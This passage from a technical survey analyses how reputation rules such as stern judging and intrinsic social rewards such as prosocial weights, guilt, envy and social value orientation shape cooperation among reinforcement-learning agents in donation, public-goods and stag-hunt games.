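The digits have the values 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 1001 is 8 + 1 = 9. Rule 9 is stern judging. Rule 3 is image scoring with two labels, since the new label records only the action. Rule 11 is simple standing, under which an agent becomes bad only by refusing a good partner. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) calls simple standing L3, after its place in the leading eight. L3 is therefore a different rule from assessment rule 3.

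An action rule uses the same kind of code to give the agent's choice, with 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting:

| Action rule | Own label 0, partner 0 | Own label 0, partner 1 | Own label 1, partner 0 | Own label 1, partner 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0000) | defect | defect | defect | defect |
| 5 (0101) | defect | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| 10 (1010) | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect |
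| 15 (1111) | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |

Action rule 5 cooperates only with partners labelled 1, and rule 10 only with partners labelled 0. Rule 15 always cooperates and rule 0 always defects. None of the four depends on the agent's own label, although the code allows rules that do. When Nowak and Sigmund tried strategies based only on the player's own score, fewer than 0.1% of interactions were cooperative.

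Many papers use "social norm" to mean only the assessment rule, while *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* uses it to mean an assessment rule and an action rule together.

### Five encounters under stern judging

Four agents play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1 under assessment rule 9. K and L follow action rule 5, M always cooperates and N always defects. All start with label 1. The two agents in each encounter choose at the same time, and each gets a new label based on its own action and the label its partner had before the encounter.

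| Encounter | Actions | Payoffs | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| K meets N | K cooperates, N defects | K −1, N 5 | K 1, N 0 |
| L meets N | both defect | L 0, N 0 | L 1, N 0 |
| M meets N | M cooperates, N defects | M −1, N 5 | M 0, N 0 |
| K meets M | K defects, M cooperates | K 5, M −1 | K 1, M 1 |
| L meets M | both cooperate | L 4, M 4 | L 1, M 1 |

L refuses N and keeps its good label. Under rule 3, the same refusal would have left L with label 0, the same label as N. M loses its good label by helping N, so K refuses M in the next encounter, but M regains its good label by cooperating with K.

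N has earned 10, more than any other agent. It got 5 from K before it had a bad record and 5 from M, an agent that helps everyone. If M had also followed rule 5, N would have earned only the 5 from its first encounter. Stern judging penalises agents like M because their help keeps defection profitable.

### What a good label is worth

Whether a selfish agent should cooperate depends on how many of its partners act on labels. Suppose a share x of partners follow action rule 5 and the rest always defect. Pairs form at random, labels are public and correct, and partners don't change their rules. The agent meets a partner with label 1.

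If it cooperates, it pays c and carries label 1 into its next encounter. If it defects, it pays nothing and carries label 0. In the next encounter it has a chance x of meeting a partner that follows rule 5, which gives it b only if its label is 1. The good label is therefore worth xb one step later, or γxb now, where γ is the discount factor. There is no further effect, because the agent's next action replaces the label. Cooperating pays when

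γxb > c, or equivalently x > c / (γb)

With a partner labelled 0 there is nothing to weigh up. Defecting saves c and also earns the good label. An agent therefore does best to follow rule 5 when x is above the threshold, and to defect against everyone when it is below. These are the thresholds for several versions of the game (own calculation), with the equivalent multiplication factor f from the two-player public goods game:

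| b/c | f | Threshold at γ = 0.9 | Threshold at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

At a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 5 and γ = 0.99, only about one partner in five has to act on labels. Nowak and Sigmund's model gives nearly the same share. In it, helping everyone earns more than helping no one when the share of players that check scores exceeds c(2 − w)/(bwq). Here w is the chance of another round, which corresponds to the discount factor γ, and q is the chance of knowing a recipient's score. With w = 0.99, q = 1 and b/c = 5, the threshold is 0.204 (own calculation). Anastassacos and colleagues saw cooperation take hold among learning agents when about 20% of the population were steering agents, which never learn and always follow rule 5.

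The calculation also explains the problem with assessment rule 3. Under this rule, cooperating with a partner labelled 0 also earns a good label, so the agent should help bad partners as well as good ones whenever γxb exceeds c. The combination of assessment rule 3 and action rule 5, which Anastassacos and colleagues call a stable equilibrium, is therefore stable only in a weak sense. If no one ever has a bad label, rules 5 and 15 lead to the same actions and earn the same, but a few wrong labels are enough to give rule 15 the advantage.

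Partners also have to know an agent's label to act on it. If a partner knows the label only with probability q and otherwise helps anyway, a good label is worth γxqb. When every partner follows rule 5 and γ is close to 1, cooperation requires q > c/b, the condition Nowak and Sigmund are best known for. If b/c is 5, partners have to know the label more than a fifth of the time.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups if each action has a fixed number of witnesses. In simulations where about ten players saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Problems also arise when labels are wrong or observers disagree about them.

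### Why defection is still an equilibrium

If no partner acts on labels, x is zero and a good label brings no benefit. An agent that cooperates then loses c and gets nothing in return, so an agent that expects everyone else to defect should defect too. Stern judging can't prevent this. When everyone defects, an agent gets label 1 if its partner is labelled 0, and label 0 if its partner is labelled 1. On average half the defectors are labelled good, and the labels don't indicate who would cooperate.

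The long-run average payoffs per encounter, with b = 5 and c = 1, show how reputation has changed the game (own calculation):

| This agent's action rule | Everyone else follows rule 5 | Everyone else always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 |

The −0.5 arises because half of the defectors are labelled good, and an agent following rule 5 loses 1 each time it helps one of them and gets nothing back. Without labels, a defector among cooperators would earn 5 per encounter, and defecting would be the better choice in both columns. With stern judging, a defector among agents that follow rule 5 soon gets a permanent bad label and earns nothing. Each action rule is now the best reply to a population that already follows it.

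Anastassacos and colleagues argue that this has the structure of a stag hunt. In the version described earlier, cooperating was worthwhile only if a player thought its partner more likely than not to cooperate. Here, at a ratio of 5, only a fifth of partners need to act on labels. However, a single agent gains nothing by starting to cooperate among defectors, so enough agents have to change together to pass the threshold.

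### The mirror convention

Cooperation also requires agents to agree on which label means good. Suppose everyone follows action rule 10 and cooperates only with partners labelled 0. Under stern judging (assessment rule 9), an agent that cooperates with a partner labelled 0 gets label 0, and so does an agent that defects against a partner labelled 1. Everyone ends up with label 0 and cooperates. The payoffs and threshold are the same as under action rule 5, because swapping the two labels throughout leaves stern judging unchanged.

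Assessment rule 3 lacks this symmetry because it gives label 1 to every agent that cooperates. Agents following rule 10 would therefore refuse exactly those partners that had just cooperated. Stern judging solves the problem of justified refusals, but the agents must still settle what the labels mean.

If agents follow different conventions, the incentives work against each other. Suppose a share x of partners follow rule 5 and a share y follow rule 10. An agent labelled 1 gains help from the first group but loses it from the second, so the label is worth γ(x − y)b. Cooperating with a partner labelled 1 is worthwhile only if that value exceeds c. With b/c = 5 and γ = 0.99, a 60 to 40 split between the two rules puts it just below c (own calculation). A selfish agent in that population should defect against everyone, even though every partner would cooperate with agents carrying one label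 or the other.

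## What learners do with reputations assigned by a fixed rule

Stern judging gives a population a cooperative equilibrium, but learning agents still have to find it. In 2021 Anastassacos and colleagues tested whether independent learners do by training 10 Q-learners in the donation game. A central observer applied stern judging after every encounter and assigned the wrong label about one time in a thousand. Training lasted 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters each, or about 40 encounters per agent per episode. The agents chose a random action 10% of the time throughout. The researchers ran each setting with 20 random seeds and calculated the cooperation level from the rewards in the second half of training.

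At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10, the agents cooperated about 40% of the time. At a ratio of 5, they did hardly any better than under assessment rule 0, which gives every agent label 0 whatever it does. Most learned to ignore the labels and defect against everyone. Evolutionary models of a population this size, with the same rule and a ratio of 5, predict much more cooperation, which Anastassacos and colleagues put at 75% in one passage and 70% in another.

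The threshold calculated earlier helps explain why the ratio matters. At a ratio of 10, an agent should cooperate if about a tenth of its partners act on labels. Each agent here has nine possible partners, so one partner that has picked up action rule 5 by chance is enough. At a ratio of 5, two are needed (own calculation). The 40% is also an average over runs of a game with two equilibria, so it could come from a few runs that reached full cooperation and many that failed.

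Evolutionary models probably do better because their players copy others that earn more in total. The total for a player following rule 5 already includes the help its good label brought in. The copier therefore doesn't need to know which action earned that help, whereas a Q-learner has to work that out one action at a time.

### A few agents that never learn

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies: a self-play reward and steering agents. The self-play reward is an intrinsic reward based on how well an agent's policy would do against a copy of itself. Steering agents replace some of the learners and always follow action rule 5. This rule always chooses the action that earns label 1 under stern judging, so a steering agent keeps that label apart from rare labelling errors.

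With a ratio of 5 and 50,000 episodes of training, cooperation jumped once 2 of the 10 agents were steering agents. Populations of other sizes needed the same share. The learners ended up following rule 5 too. The steering agents had already fixed which label meant good, so the learners did not settle on the mirror convention, rule 10. They also did not settle on helping everyone, which stern judging penalises. Steering agents helped only when the assessment rule was effective. Under rule 0 every partner carries label 0, so an agent that follows rule 5 never cooperates.

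The threshold derived earlier, c/(γb), is 0.202 for these settings. In a group of 10, a learner meets a steering agent in 11% of its encounters if there is one and in 22% if there are two, so the theory predicts a jump between one and two, which is where the experiment found it. This is a coarse test because a group of 10 can't produce a share between 11% and 22%. With two steering agents, cooperating with a good partner is at first worth only 0.10 more than defecting, in a game where payoffs range from −1 to 5 per encounter. The advantage grows with each learner that starts to act on labels, which would explain why the change was so sudden.

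### Which action earned the reward

The benefit of a good label comes one encounter later, from a different partner. Suppose a learner cooperates with a partner labelled 1, which reduces its reward by 1 and earns it a good label. It then meets a steering agent and defects. The steering agent helps it because of its good label, so the learner receives 5. Q-learning counts that 5 towards its estimate for defecting, even though the learner received it because it had cooperated in the previous encounter.

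The later reward of 5 can still raise the estimate for the earlier cooperation through the update's future-reward term, but only if the state includes the agent's own label.

Anastassacos and colleagues describe action rules that depend on both players' labels, but in their account of the learning method they write that "states correspond to opponents' reputations". Taken literally, this means that the next state is just the next partner's label. That partner is drawn at random, so the agent's action has almost no effect on the label, and the agent's estimate of future reward is the same after cooperating as after defecting. The current partner responds to the label the agent already has, so the agent's choice doesn't affect that partner's action either. Cooperating therefore differs from defecting only in reducing the agent's immediate reward.

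If the state does include the agent's own label, cooperating with a good partner leads to states worth xb more, where x is the share of partners that follow rule 5. The advantage of cooperating is then γxb − c. For b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, with all other partners defecting, the estimates should approach these values (own calculation):

| Partners that follow rule 5 | Advantage of cooperating, own label in the state | Advantage of cooperating, own label missing |
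|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | −0.45 | −1 |
| 2 of 9 | 0.10 | −1 |
| 5 of 9 | 1.75 | −1 |
| 9 of 9 | 3.95 | −1 |

On the literal reading, no number of steering agents should make cooperation the better-rated action, at least once behaviour has settled down. Yet the learners cooperated. The simplest explanation is that the program did show agents their own label, though the published description doesn't settle this. That explanation fits the paper's self-play reward, which takes an agent's own label as an input. But the learned rules that the text discusses are 0, 5, 10 and 15, the four available to an agent that sees only its partner's label.

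The agents may also have learned to cooperate without their own label, because their behaviour does not settle during training. While cooperation has the higher estimate, an agent cooperates for long stretches, usually has a good label and earns roughly xb − c per encounter with a good partner. While defection has the higher estimate, its label is usually bad when it meets such partners, and it earns close to nothing. The estimate for the action it mostly takes follows these earnings quickly, while the other estimate lags. Banchio and Mantegazza found that this kind of lag can sustain cooperation between learners without any reputations. Here it would favor cooperation when xb exceeds c, so when b/c is 5, x must be above 0.20. The match between the experiment and the theoretical threshold is therefore not evidence that the learners connected their labels with the actions that earned them.

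### Learners that see both labels

Later experiments are more encouraging. In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) found that stern judging sustained cooperation among independent Q-learners in a model where agents also belonged to groups. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) trained 500 Q-learners that saw both their own label and their partner's. As in the 2021 experiment, the agents met in random pairs and a central system assigned the labels.

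These populations learned to cooperate selectively under stern judging and simple standing. They collapsed to mutual defection under image scoring, a rule that labels everyone bad, and shunning, which gives a good label only for cooperating with a good partner. In the successful runs, selective cooperation and defection competed at first, then the population shifted rapidly to selective cooperation once enough agents had adopted it. The shift took fewer selective agents under stern judging than under simple standing.

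The update method also mattered. Chiva Gil compared four variants under stern judging and found that the tipping point was easier to reach both with noisier updates and with updates whose effective size depended on how often an agent visited a state and took an action. The second finding suggests that the lag between estimates can help even when agents see their own labels.

Chiva Gil concludes that reputation works substantially better for learning agents than earlier work had reported, and that the learning algorithm and the choice of state are crucial. This is good evidence that the 2021 failure isn't a general result about Q-learning. But the three-page summary doesn't report an experiment that changes only the state, and its populations were also 50 times larger, so it is still unknown how much of the improvement comes from showing agents their own labels.

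*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical condition under which a policy is a stable outcome of learning. Assuming every agent follows the policy, they calculate the discounted return from each action an agent could take before going back to it. If the policy's own action is strictly the best in every situation, Q-learning agents return to the policy after a small disturbance.

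Their agents also see both labels, although they know a partner's label only with probability q and otherwise treat the partner as good. For a population following action rule 5 under image scoring, the condition for stability is

γq > c/b

This is the condition derived earlier, with every partner acting on labels. Agents must care more about the future when they know fewer labels. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, γ must exceed 0.22 if agents know 90% of labels, 0.40 if they know half and 0.80 if they know a quarter (own calculation). For the leading eight combinations, the condition is γ > c/b when agents know nearly every label.

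In simulations of 100 agents with q = 0.9, a ratio of 5 and γ = 0.999, the agents initially rated defection highest and then learned rule 5. These agents used image scoring and were built to always defect against bad partners, so they learned only whether to cooperate with good ones. This removed the choice that makes image scoring fail. Chiva Gil's learners had that choice and ended up defecting under image scoring. Geng and colleagues found a more relevant result in a separate set of simulations, where agents starting from defection could reach each of the leading eight.

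Defection is also stable, so agents need a push to leave it, and Geng and colleagues argue that random variation in the agents' experience can provide one. Each update uses a batch of B recent experiences, and a small batch sometimes makes cooperation look better than it is. If enough agents try cooperating at once, it does become better. For two identical learners in a stag hunt, the rate of escape from defection falls exponentially with B/α, where α is the learning rate. With the paper's payoffs and α = 0.1, adding 16 experiences to the batch makes an escape about 22,000 times rarer (own calculation, from a formula that applies to large batches and rare exploration).

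Dividing the learning rate by ten has the same effect in this formula as multiplying the batch size by ten. Anastassacos and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of Geng and colleagues' rate. They also kept exploration at 10%, whereas Geng and colleagues started it at 100% in their reputation runs and reduced it to 1%. Either difference might have helped keep the 2021 learners defecting, though the formula describes a simpler game than theirs.

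### Tracing a reward through other agents

A table can easily include two labels, but real reputations are often long histories of ratings. An agent's action can also affect its rewards by many routes, which Lin and colleagues call the influence attribution problem. When an agent helps a partner, the partner rates it, and the rating changes how later partners treat it. Those partners are rated in turn, which affects how others treat them, and so on. Some of these effects eventually return to the first agent.

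*The Reciprocity Gradient* (May 2026) calculates the result of an action, whereas most reinforcement learning methods estimate it by trying the action many times and averaging the rewards that follow. In the paper's donation game, the donor chooses an amount between 0 and 1, and the recipient then gives the donor a rating between 0 and 1, which is added to the donor's public history. The ratings have no preset meaning, so the learner has to discover whether a high number is good.

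The learner first plays a batch of real episodes and records what the others do. It trains two small neural networks for each opponent, one to predict how much the opponent gives and the other to predict how it rates others. Both networks use only public information. The learner then freezes these models and replays the recorded sequence of meetings with the models in place of the opponents. Every step of the replay is differentiable, so the learner can calculate how a small change in each of its own parameters would affect its total reward. It adjusts the parameters to increase the reward, repeats this many times, and then returns to the real game for new data.

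The paper includes an example small enough to follow by hand. There are three agents, with b = 2 and c = 1. Agent 0 gives to agent 2, agent 1 then gives to agent 0, and agent 0 finally gives to agent 1. With randomly initialised networks, the three gifts are 0.503, 0.559 and 0.500. Agent 0 therefore earns

−0.503 + 2 × 0.559 − 0.500 = 0.115

If agent 0 gives slightly more in the first meeting, it pays the extra cost immediately. Agent 2 then gives it a different rating, which agent 1 reads before deciding how much to give. Leaving aside any effect on agent 0's last gift, its reward changes by

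−c + b × (rise in rating per unit given) × (rise in agent 1's gift per unit of rating)

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that giving one more unit raises agent 0's rating by 0.8, and that each unit of rating raises agent 1's gift by 0.9. Agent 0 then gives up 1 and gets back 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.44, so it should give more. The product of the two responses plays the same role as x, the share of partners acting on labels, in the earlier threshold. If agent 1 ignores ratings, the product is zero and agent 0 loses whatever it gives.

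Agent 0 can also affect its reward by rating agent 1, because agent 0 itself reads that rating when deciding on its last gift. The calculation includes all such effects. To check the calculation, Lin and colleagues changed one of the network's weights slightly and reran the episode. The reward changed at a rate within about 1% of the calculated rate.

In the hardest test, a single learner had to choose both its gifts and its ratings. One type of opponent never gave anything. The other gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were both high, so the learner had to both earn good ratings and give them to that opponent. The method reached 99% of the full-cooperation reference payoff, the same as when it had direct access to the opponents' policies.

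The comparison methods failed this test. They included TD3, a standard method for continuous actions that learns from sampled rewards, and LR2, which uses an agent's own reputation to alter its training reward. Agents trained with either method gave almost nothing, whatever their partner's reputation. Giving nothing avoids an immediate loss, and the agents did not learn to obtain the larger benefit that came later.

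Part of the 99% depended on meeting the same opponents repeatedly. When each agent gave to every other agent only once, so that its actions had consequences only through reputation, the payoff fell to 79% of the reference. The learner still adjusted its gifts to its partner's reputation, but it gave everyone the same rating. The signal for improving its ratings had become five times weaker. Increasing the group size had less effect. In tests against opponents that followed stern judging, where the learner controlled only its gifts, its payoff stayed between 93% and 95% as the population grew from 5 to 30.

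All these results concern one learner facing fixed opponents, and Lin and colleagues describe the method as a way to find the best response to an established population. It addresses the credit problem but not the choice between equilibria, because the test populations already contained agents that responded to reputation. In a population of defectors, the learner would correctly find that giving brings no return. The best response to cooperators need not be cooperation either. When the researchers adapted the method to an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with two stern-judging opponents, the learner also exploited partners in good standing by defecting against them.

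Chiva Gil's Q-learners learned from sampled rewards, as TD3 and LR2 did, and they reached cooperation. The failure of TD3 and LR2 is therefore weaker evidence against sampled learning than it might appear. The Q-learners saw their current labels directly, chose between two actions, and could benefit from a good label in the next encounter. The calculated gradient should be most useful when reputations are long or continuous and their effects are too indirect for a small table to capture.

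### Reputation inside the learning rule

In the models described so far, reputation affects an agent's learning because partners treat a well-rated agent better. Reputation can also alter how an agent learns even if no partner acts on it. Several 2026 models use this idea on a square lattice, where each Q-learner repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours.

In Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, reputation sets how often an agent experiments. Cooperating raises an agent's score, which runs from 0 to 100, and defecting lowers it. An agent with a lower score than its neighbours explores more, and one with a higher score explores less:

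εᵢ = ε₀ ^ (1 + tanh[η(Rᵢ − R̄) / 100])

Here ε₀ is the baseline exploration rate, Rᵢ is the agent's score, R̄ is its neighbours' average score, and η sets the strength and direction of the effect. With a baseline of 2% and η = 1, an agent explores about 12% of the time if its score is 50 points below its neighbours' average, and about 0.3% of the time if it is 50 points above (own calculation). Badly rated agents therefore try cooperating more often, and well-rated agents seldom defect by accident.

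This arrangement produced more cooperation than a fixed exploration rate, and reversing it produced less. Cooperation rose further when scoring was more lenient towards badly rated agents that cooperated and harsher towards well-rated agents that defected. However, intermediate baseline exploration rates caused a marked drop in cooperation, because frequent random defections broke up cooperative neighbourhoods.

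In the main experiments, reputation also influenced the agents because it made up 60% of their reward. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without reputation in the reward, and the change in exploration still had the same effect. But rewarding reputation directly had a much larger effect. When it made up 90% of the reward, almost every agent cooperated, and the differences between exploration rules shrank. *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026) uses a similar lattice, with an adjustable weight for how much reputation contributes to the learning signal.

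Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, use reputation to decide how much an agent cares about its neighbours. The reward for learning is

Fᵢ = (1 − R̄) × own payoff + R̄ × neighbours' average payoff

where R̄ is the neighbours' average reputation on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent surrounded by defectors learns mostly from its own payoff, whereas one surrounded by cooperators gives more weight to theirs.

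In this model, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. A lone cooperator gets −b and its partner gets 1 + b. Here b now stands for the cost of cooperating and 1 + b is the benefit to the partner, so this is a donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of (1 + b)/b. The population could reach full cooperation for b up to 0.42, a ratio of about 3.4 (own calculation). At b = 0.47, a ratio of about 3.1, some runs ended with roughly 80% cooperation and others with everyone defecting. At higher values, cooperation always collapsed.

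The reward formula explains why there are two possible outcomes. Cooperating lowers an agent's own average payoff by b and raises its neighbours' average payoff by (1 + b)/4, because each neighbour plays only one of its four games with that agent. Cooperating therefore increases the immediate reward when

R̄ > 4b / (1 + 5b)

The average reputation starts at 0.5, which is high enough if b is below one third. If b is higher, some neighbourhoods must first build up better reputations by chance (own calculation). Consistent with this, cooperation spread quickly in the simulations when b was low. Closer to the limit, it first dropped almost to zero and recovered only after around 100,000 steps, once clusters of well-rated cooperators had formed.

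Zhao and colleagues found cooperation only with a low learning rate and a high discount factor. Fast learners settled on defection for its immediate payoff before reputations could build up. This seems to conflict with the finding by Geng and colleagues that noisy learning helps agents escape defection. The results may differ because cooperation in Zhao and colleagues' setting has to spread from small clusters, which rapidly changing estimates can destroy.

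In both lattice models, agents choose their actions without seeing any partner's reputation. Li's agents see only their own previous action, and Zhao's see how many agents in the neighbourhood cooperated, themselves included. Agents cannot refuse to help a particular defector, so this is not indirect reciprocity. Zhao's model changes the reward that agents learn from, although, as Zhao and colleagues stress, it leaves the payoffs of the game unchanged. The new reward is in effect an intrinsic reward for helping neighbours, and reputation determines its size. An agent gives less weight to its neighbours' payoffs when they defect, which is when they are most likely to exploit it.

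## Intrinsic rewards that count what others receive

Zhao and colleagues let reputation set the weight on neighbours' payoffs. A designer can also fix that weight in advance and do without reputations. Rewards of this kind have a simple general form:

reward used in training = payoff from the game + intrinsic term

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) compute an intrinsic reward from the rewards of all the players and add it to the agent's reward from the environment. The learning algorithm stays the same. A Q-learner, for example, uses this sum as the reward r in its update.

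Adding a term that depends on other agents' payoffs to an agent's reward can change its best policy, because the term can turn an action that loses reward into one that gains it. Some added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. For example, a designer can add γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward at every step, where φ(s) is a score for each state and γ is the discount factor. This encourages moves to high-scoring states, so the agent may find the best policy sooner. Over time these additions cancel out, apart from an amount fixed by the starting state, whereas a term that depends on others' payoffs doesn't cancel in this way.

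*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) describes the change with two terms from social psychology. The given matrix contains the payoffs set by the rules. The effective matrix, which players act on, contains the value a player places on the same outcomes.

### A weight on the partner's payoff

The simplest intrinsic reward makes an agent prosocial by giving weight to its partner's payoff. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define the agent's reward as

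(1 − w) × own payoff + w × partner's payoff

In the four-coin public goods game, contributing changes the agent's own payoff by 2f − 4 and raises its partner's by 2f. The agent's reward therefore changes by

(1 − w)(2f − 4) + w · 2f = 2f − 4(1 − w)

Contributing pays when f > 2(1 − w), whatever the partner does. At f = 1.5, w must exceed 0.25. These are the effective payoffs at f = 1.5 for three weights (own calculation):

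| Weight w | Both contribute | Only this player contributes | Only the partner contributes | Neither contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

At a weight of 0.25 the agent is indifferent, and at 0.5 it does better by contributing in both cases. In the donation game, an agent with weight w does better by donating when w > c/(b + c), so it needs a weight above about 0.17 when the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) is 5, and above about 0.09 when the ratio is 10.

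With a weight of one half, the agent contributes exactly when f is above 1, which is when the pair gains. With a higher weight, it can contribute even when the pair loses. At w = 0.75, for example, it contributes at f = 0.6, where the pair puts in 4 coins and gets back 2.4. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore mostly consider weights of up to one half.

The weakness appears when the partner is selfish. At f = 1.5 and w = 0.5, the prosocial agent contributes and its partner defects, leaving the agent with 3 coins and the partner with 7. Further training won't correct this, because the agent's own reward is 5 if it contributes and 4 if it doesn't. The partner has no reason to change either. An agent that follows action rule 5 would refuse to help once the defector had a bad label, but a fixed prosocial weight doesn't depend on the partner's label.

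If the agent counts the average payoff of the others, the weight w must be larger in larger groups, because each member gets a smaller share of the agent's contribution. With n players, contributing increases the agent's total reward when f > n(1 − w). In a group of five with f = 1.5, w must exceed 0.7. If the agent counts the sum of the others' payoffs instead, a weight of 0.37 is enough (own calculation). However, Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that in a large group the sum can swamp an agent's own reward.

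### When one prosocial agent is enough

Prosocial agents fare better in stag hunts, where a selfish partner also gets more by cooperating if the other agent cooperates. In the stag hunt described earlier, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0 while its partner gets 3. Cooperating alone is worth 3w to a prosocial agent, so a weight above one third makes cooperating better whatever the partner does (own calculation). A selfish partner that learns this will cooperate too, because it then gets 4 instead of 3. The prosocial agent also gets 4, the highest payoff in the game.

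Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in two-player stag hunts with two actions, raising the weight either player puts on the other's reward widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair reaches cooperation. Above some weight, cooperation is the only stable outcome.

In the matrix experiments, two agents that hunt together get 2 each, an agent that forages always gets 1, and an agent that hunts alone gets a lower payoff, which the researchers varied. If hunting alone pays −2, a selfish agent should hunt only if it thinks its partner is more than 75% likely to hunt. Putting a weight of one half on the partner's payoff lowers that threshold to 37.5%. But hunting alone does nothing for a partner that forages, so two foragers remain stable at any weight below 1 (own calculation). In the simulations, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though neither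 guaranteed cooperation.

With five agents, the effect of making one prosocial depended on which agents played each other. When four agents played only with a central fifth, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt, but one prosocial agent made little difference when every agent played with every other. In another game, each agent chose how much effort to make, and the lowest effort determined everyone's benefit. Groups coordinated poorly in this game even when all five agents were prosocial.

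Agents also have to discover the cooperative outcome. In one grid game, agents could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured and gave both of them 2. Making one agent prosocial helped, since its partner easily learned to wait once the prosocial agent did. In another game, a stag chased the nearest agent, and the pair earned a reward only if both stepped on it together. Making one agent prosocial brought little benefit there, because the chased agent usually met the stag alone early in training and learned to avoid it even if it was prosocial.

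These results give a selfish designer a reason to build a prosocial agent, provided the game is a stag hunt and the partner is still learning. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that selfish play is better if the partner won't adapt.

### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues used a reward that depends on differences between payoffs. They took it from a model of human behaviour by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

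uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(n − 1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own payoff and rⱼ is another player's. The α term reduces the agent's reward when others earn more than it does, and the β term reduces it when the agent earns more than they do. Hughes and colleagues loosely compare the first to envy and the second to guilt. (This α has nothing to do with the learning rate.)

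In the four-coin game, a defector always ends up 4 coins ahead of a lone contributor. At f = 1.5, defecting against a contributor is worth 7 − 4β to an agent that feels guilt, and contributing is worth 6. Contributing is better if β exceeds 0.25, the same threshold as for the prosocial weight. But against a defector, contributing is worth 3, which envy lowers to 3 − 4α, and defecting is worth 4, so the agent should defect. Guilt above the threshold turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and the agent stops contributing once it learns that its partner won't (own calculation).

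The protection is weaker in larger groups, where a guilty agent compares itself with other contributors as well as with free-riders. Take five players with 4 coins each, f = 3, β = 0.6 and no envy. If four contribute and one does not, each contributor gets 9.6 coins and the free-rider gets 13.6. A contributor that stopped would get 11.2 coins but lose 1.8 to guilt towards the remaining three, leaving it with 9.4, so it keeps contributing even though the free-rider earns more. With two free-riders, stopping becomes the better choice and cooperation collapses (own calculation).

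In Cleanup and Harvest, players receive rewards at different times, so comparing rewards step by step would reveal little. Each agent instead compares running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Even this small guilt weight, β, can have a large effect because the totals are large. If a total keeps 97.5% of its value at each step, the rate Wang and colleagues used, an agent that earns 1 per step builds up a total of 40. It would then lose 2 per step to guilt if the others earned nothing (own calculation).

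Guilt helped in Cleanup, but envy did not. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned much more than ordinary learners did. Cleaning directly reduces guilt because it produces apples for the others. However, guilt helped only when a large share of the group was guilty, and Hughes and colleagues call guilty agents "quite exploitable".

Harvest gave nearly the opposite result. Guilt brought only a small improvement even when all five agents had it, whereas one envious agent was enough to make harvesting sustainable. Agents in both games can fire a beam that takes 1 reward from the user and 50 from the target. The envious agent fired it at agents that took too many apples, and they learned to take fewer. This kept the apples growing, but the penalties removed a great deal of reward.

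The researchers delayed the intrinsic reward to test whether its timing mattered, and the benefits of guilt in Cleanup and of envy in Harvest disappeared. Inequity aversion therefore changes which outcomes an agent prefers and also penalises defection soon after it happens, well before the group suffers the loss.

Envy can also be purely destructive. In a two-player test, one agent had twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer one's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples.

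### Target shares and mixed populations

Social value orientation describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee and colleagues express it as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

An agent has a target angle θ* and receives

own reward − k · |θ* − θ|

where k sets the strength of the preference. A target of 0° means the agent wants all the reward for itself, 45° means it wants equal shares, and 90° means it wants the others to receive everything. The angle depends only on the shares, so an agent with a 45° target is as satisfied when everyone gets 1 as when everyone gets 10, apart from its own reward.

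McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In uniform populations every agent had the same target, and in mixed ones the targets varied around an average. The table shows total reward and equality for some of the populations. Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

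| Population | Target angle | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 45° average | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 75° average | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

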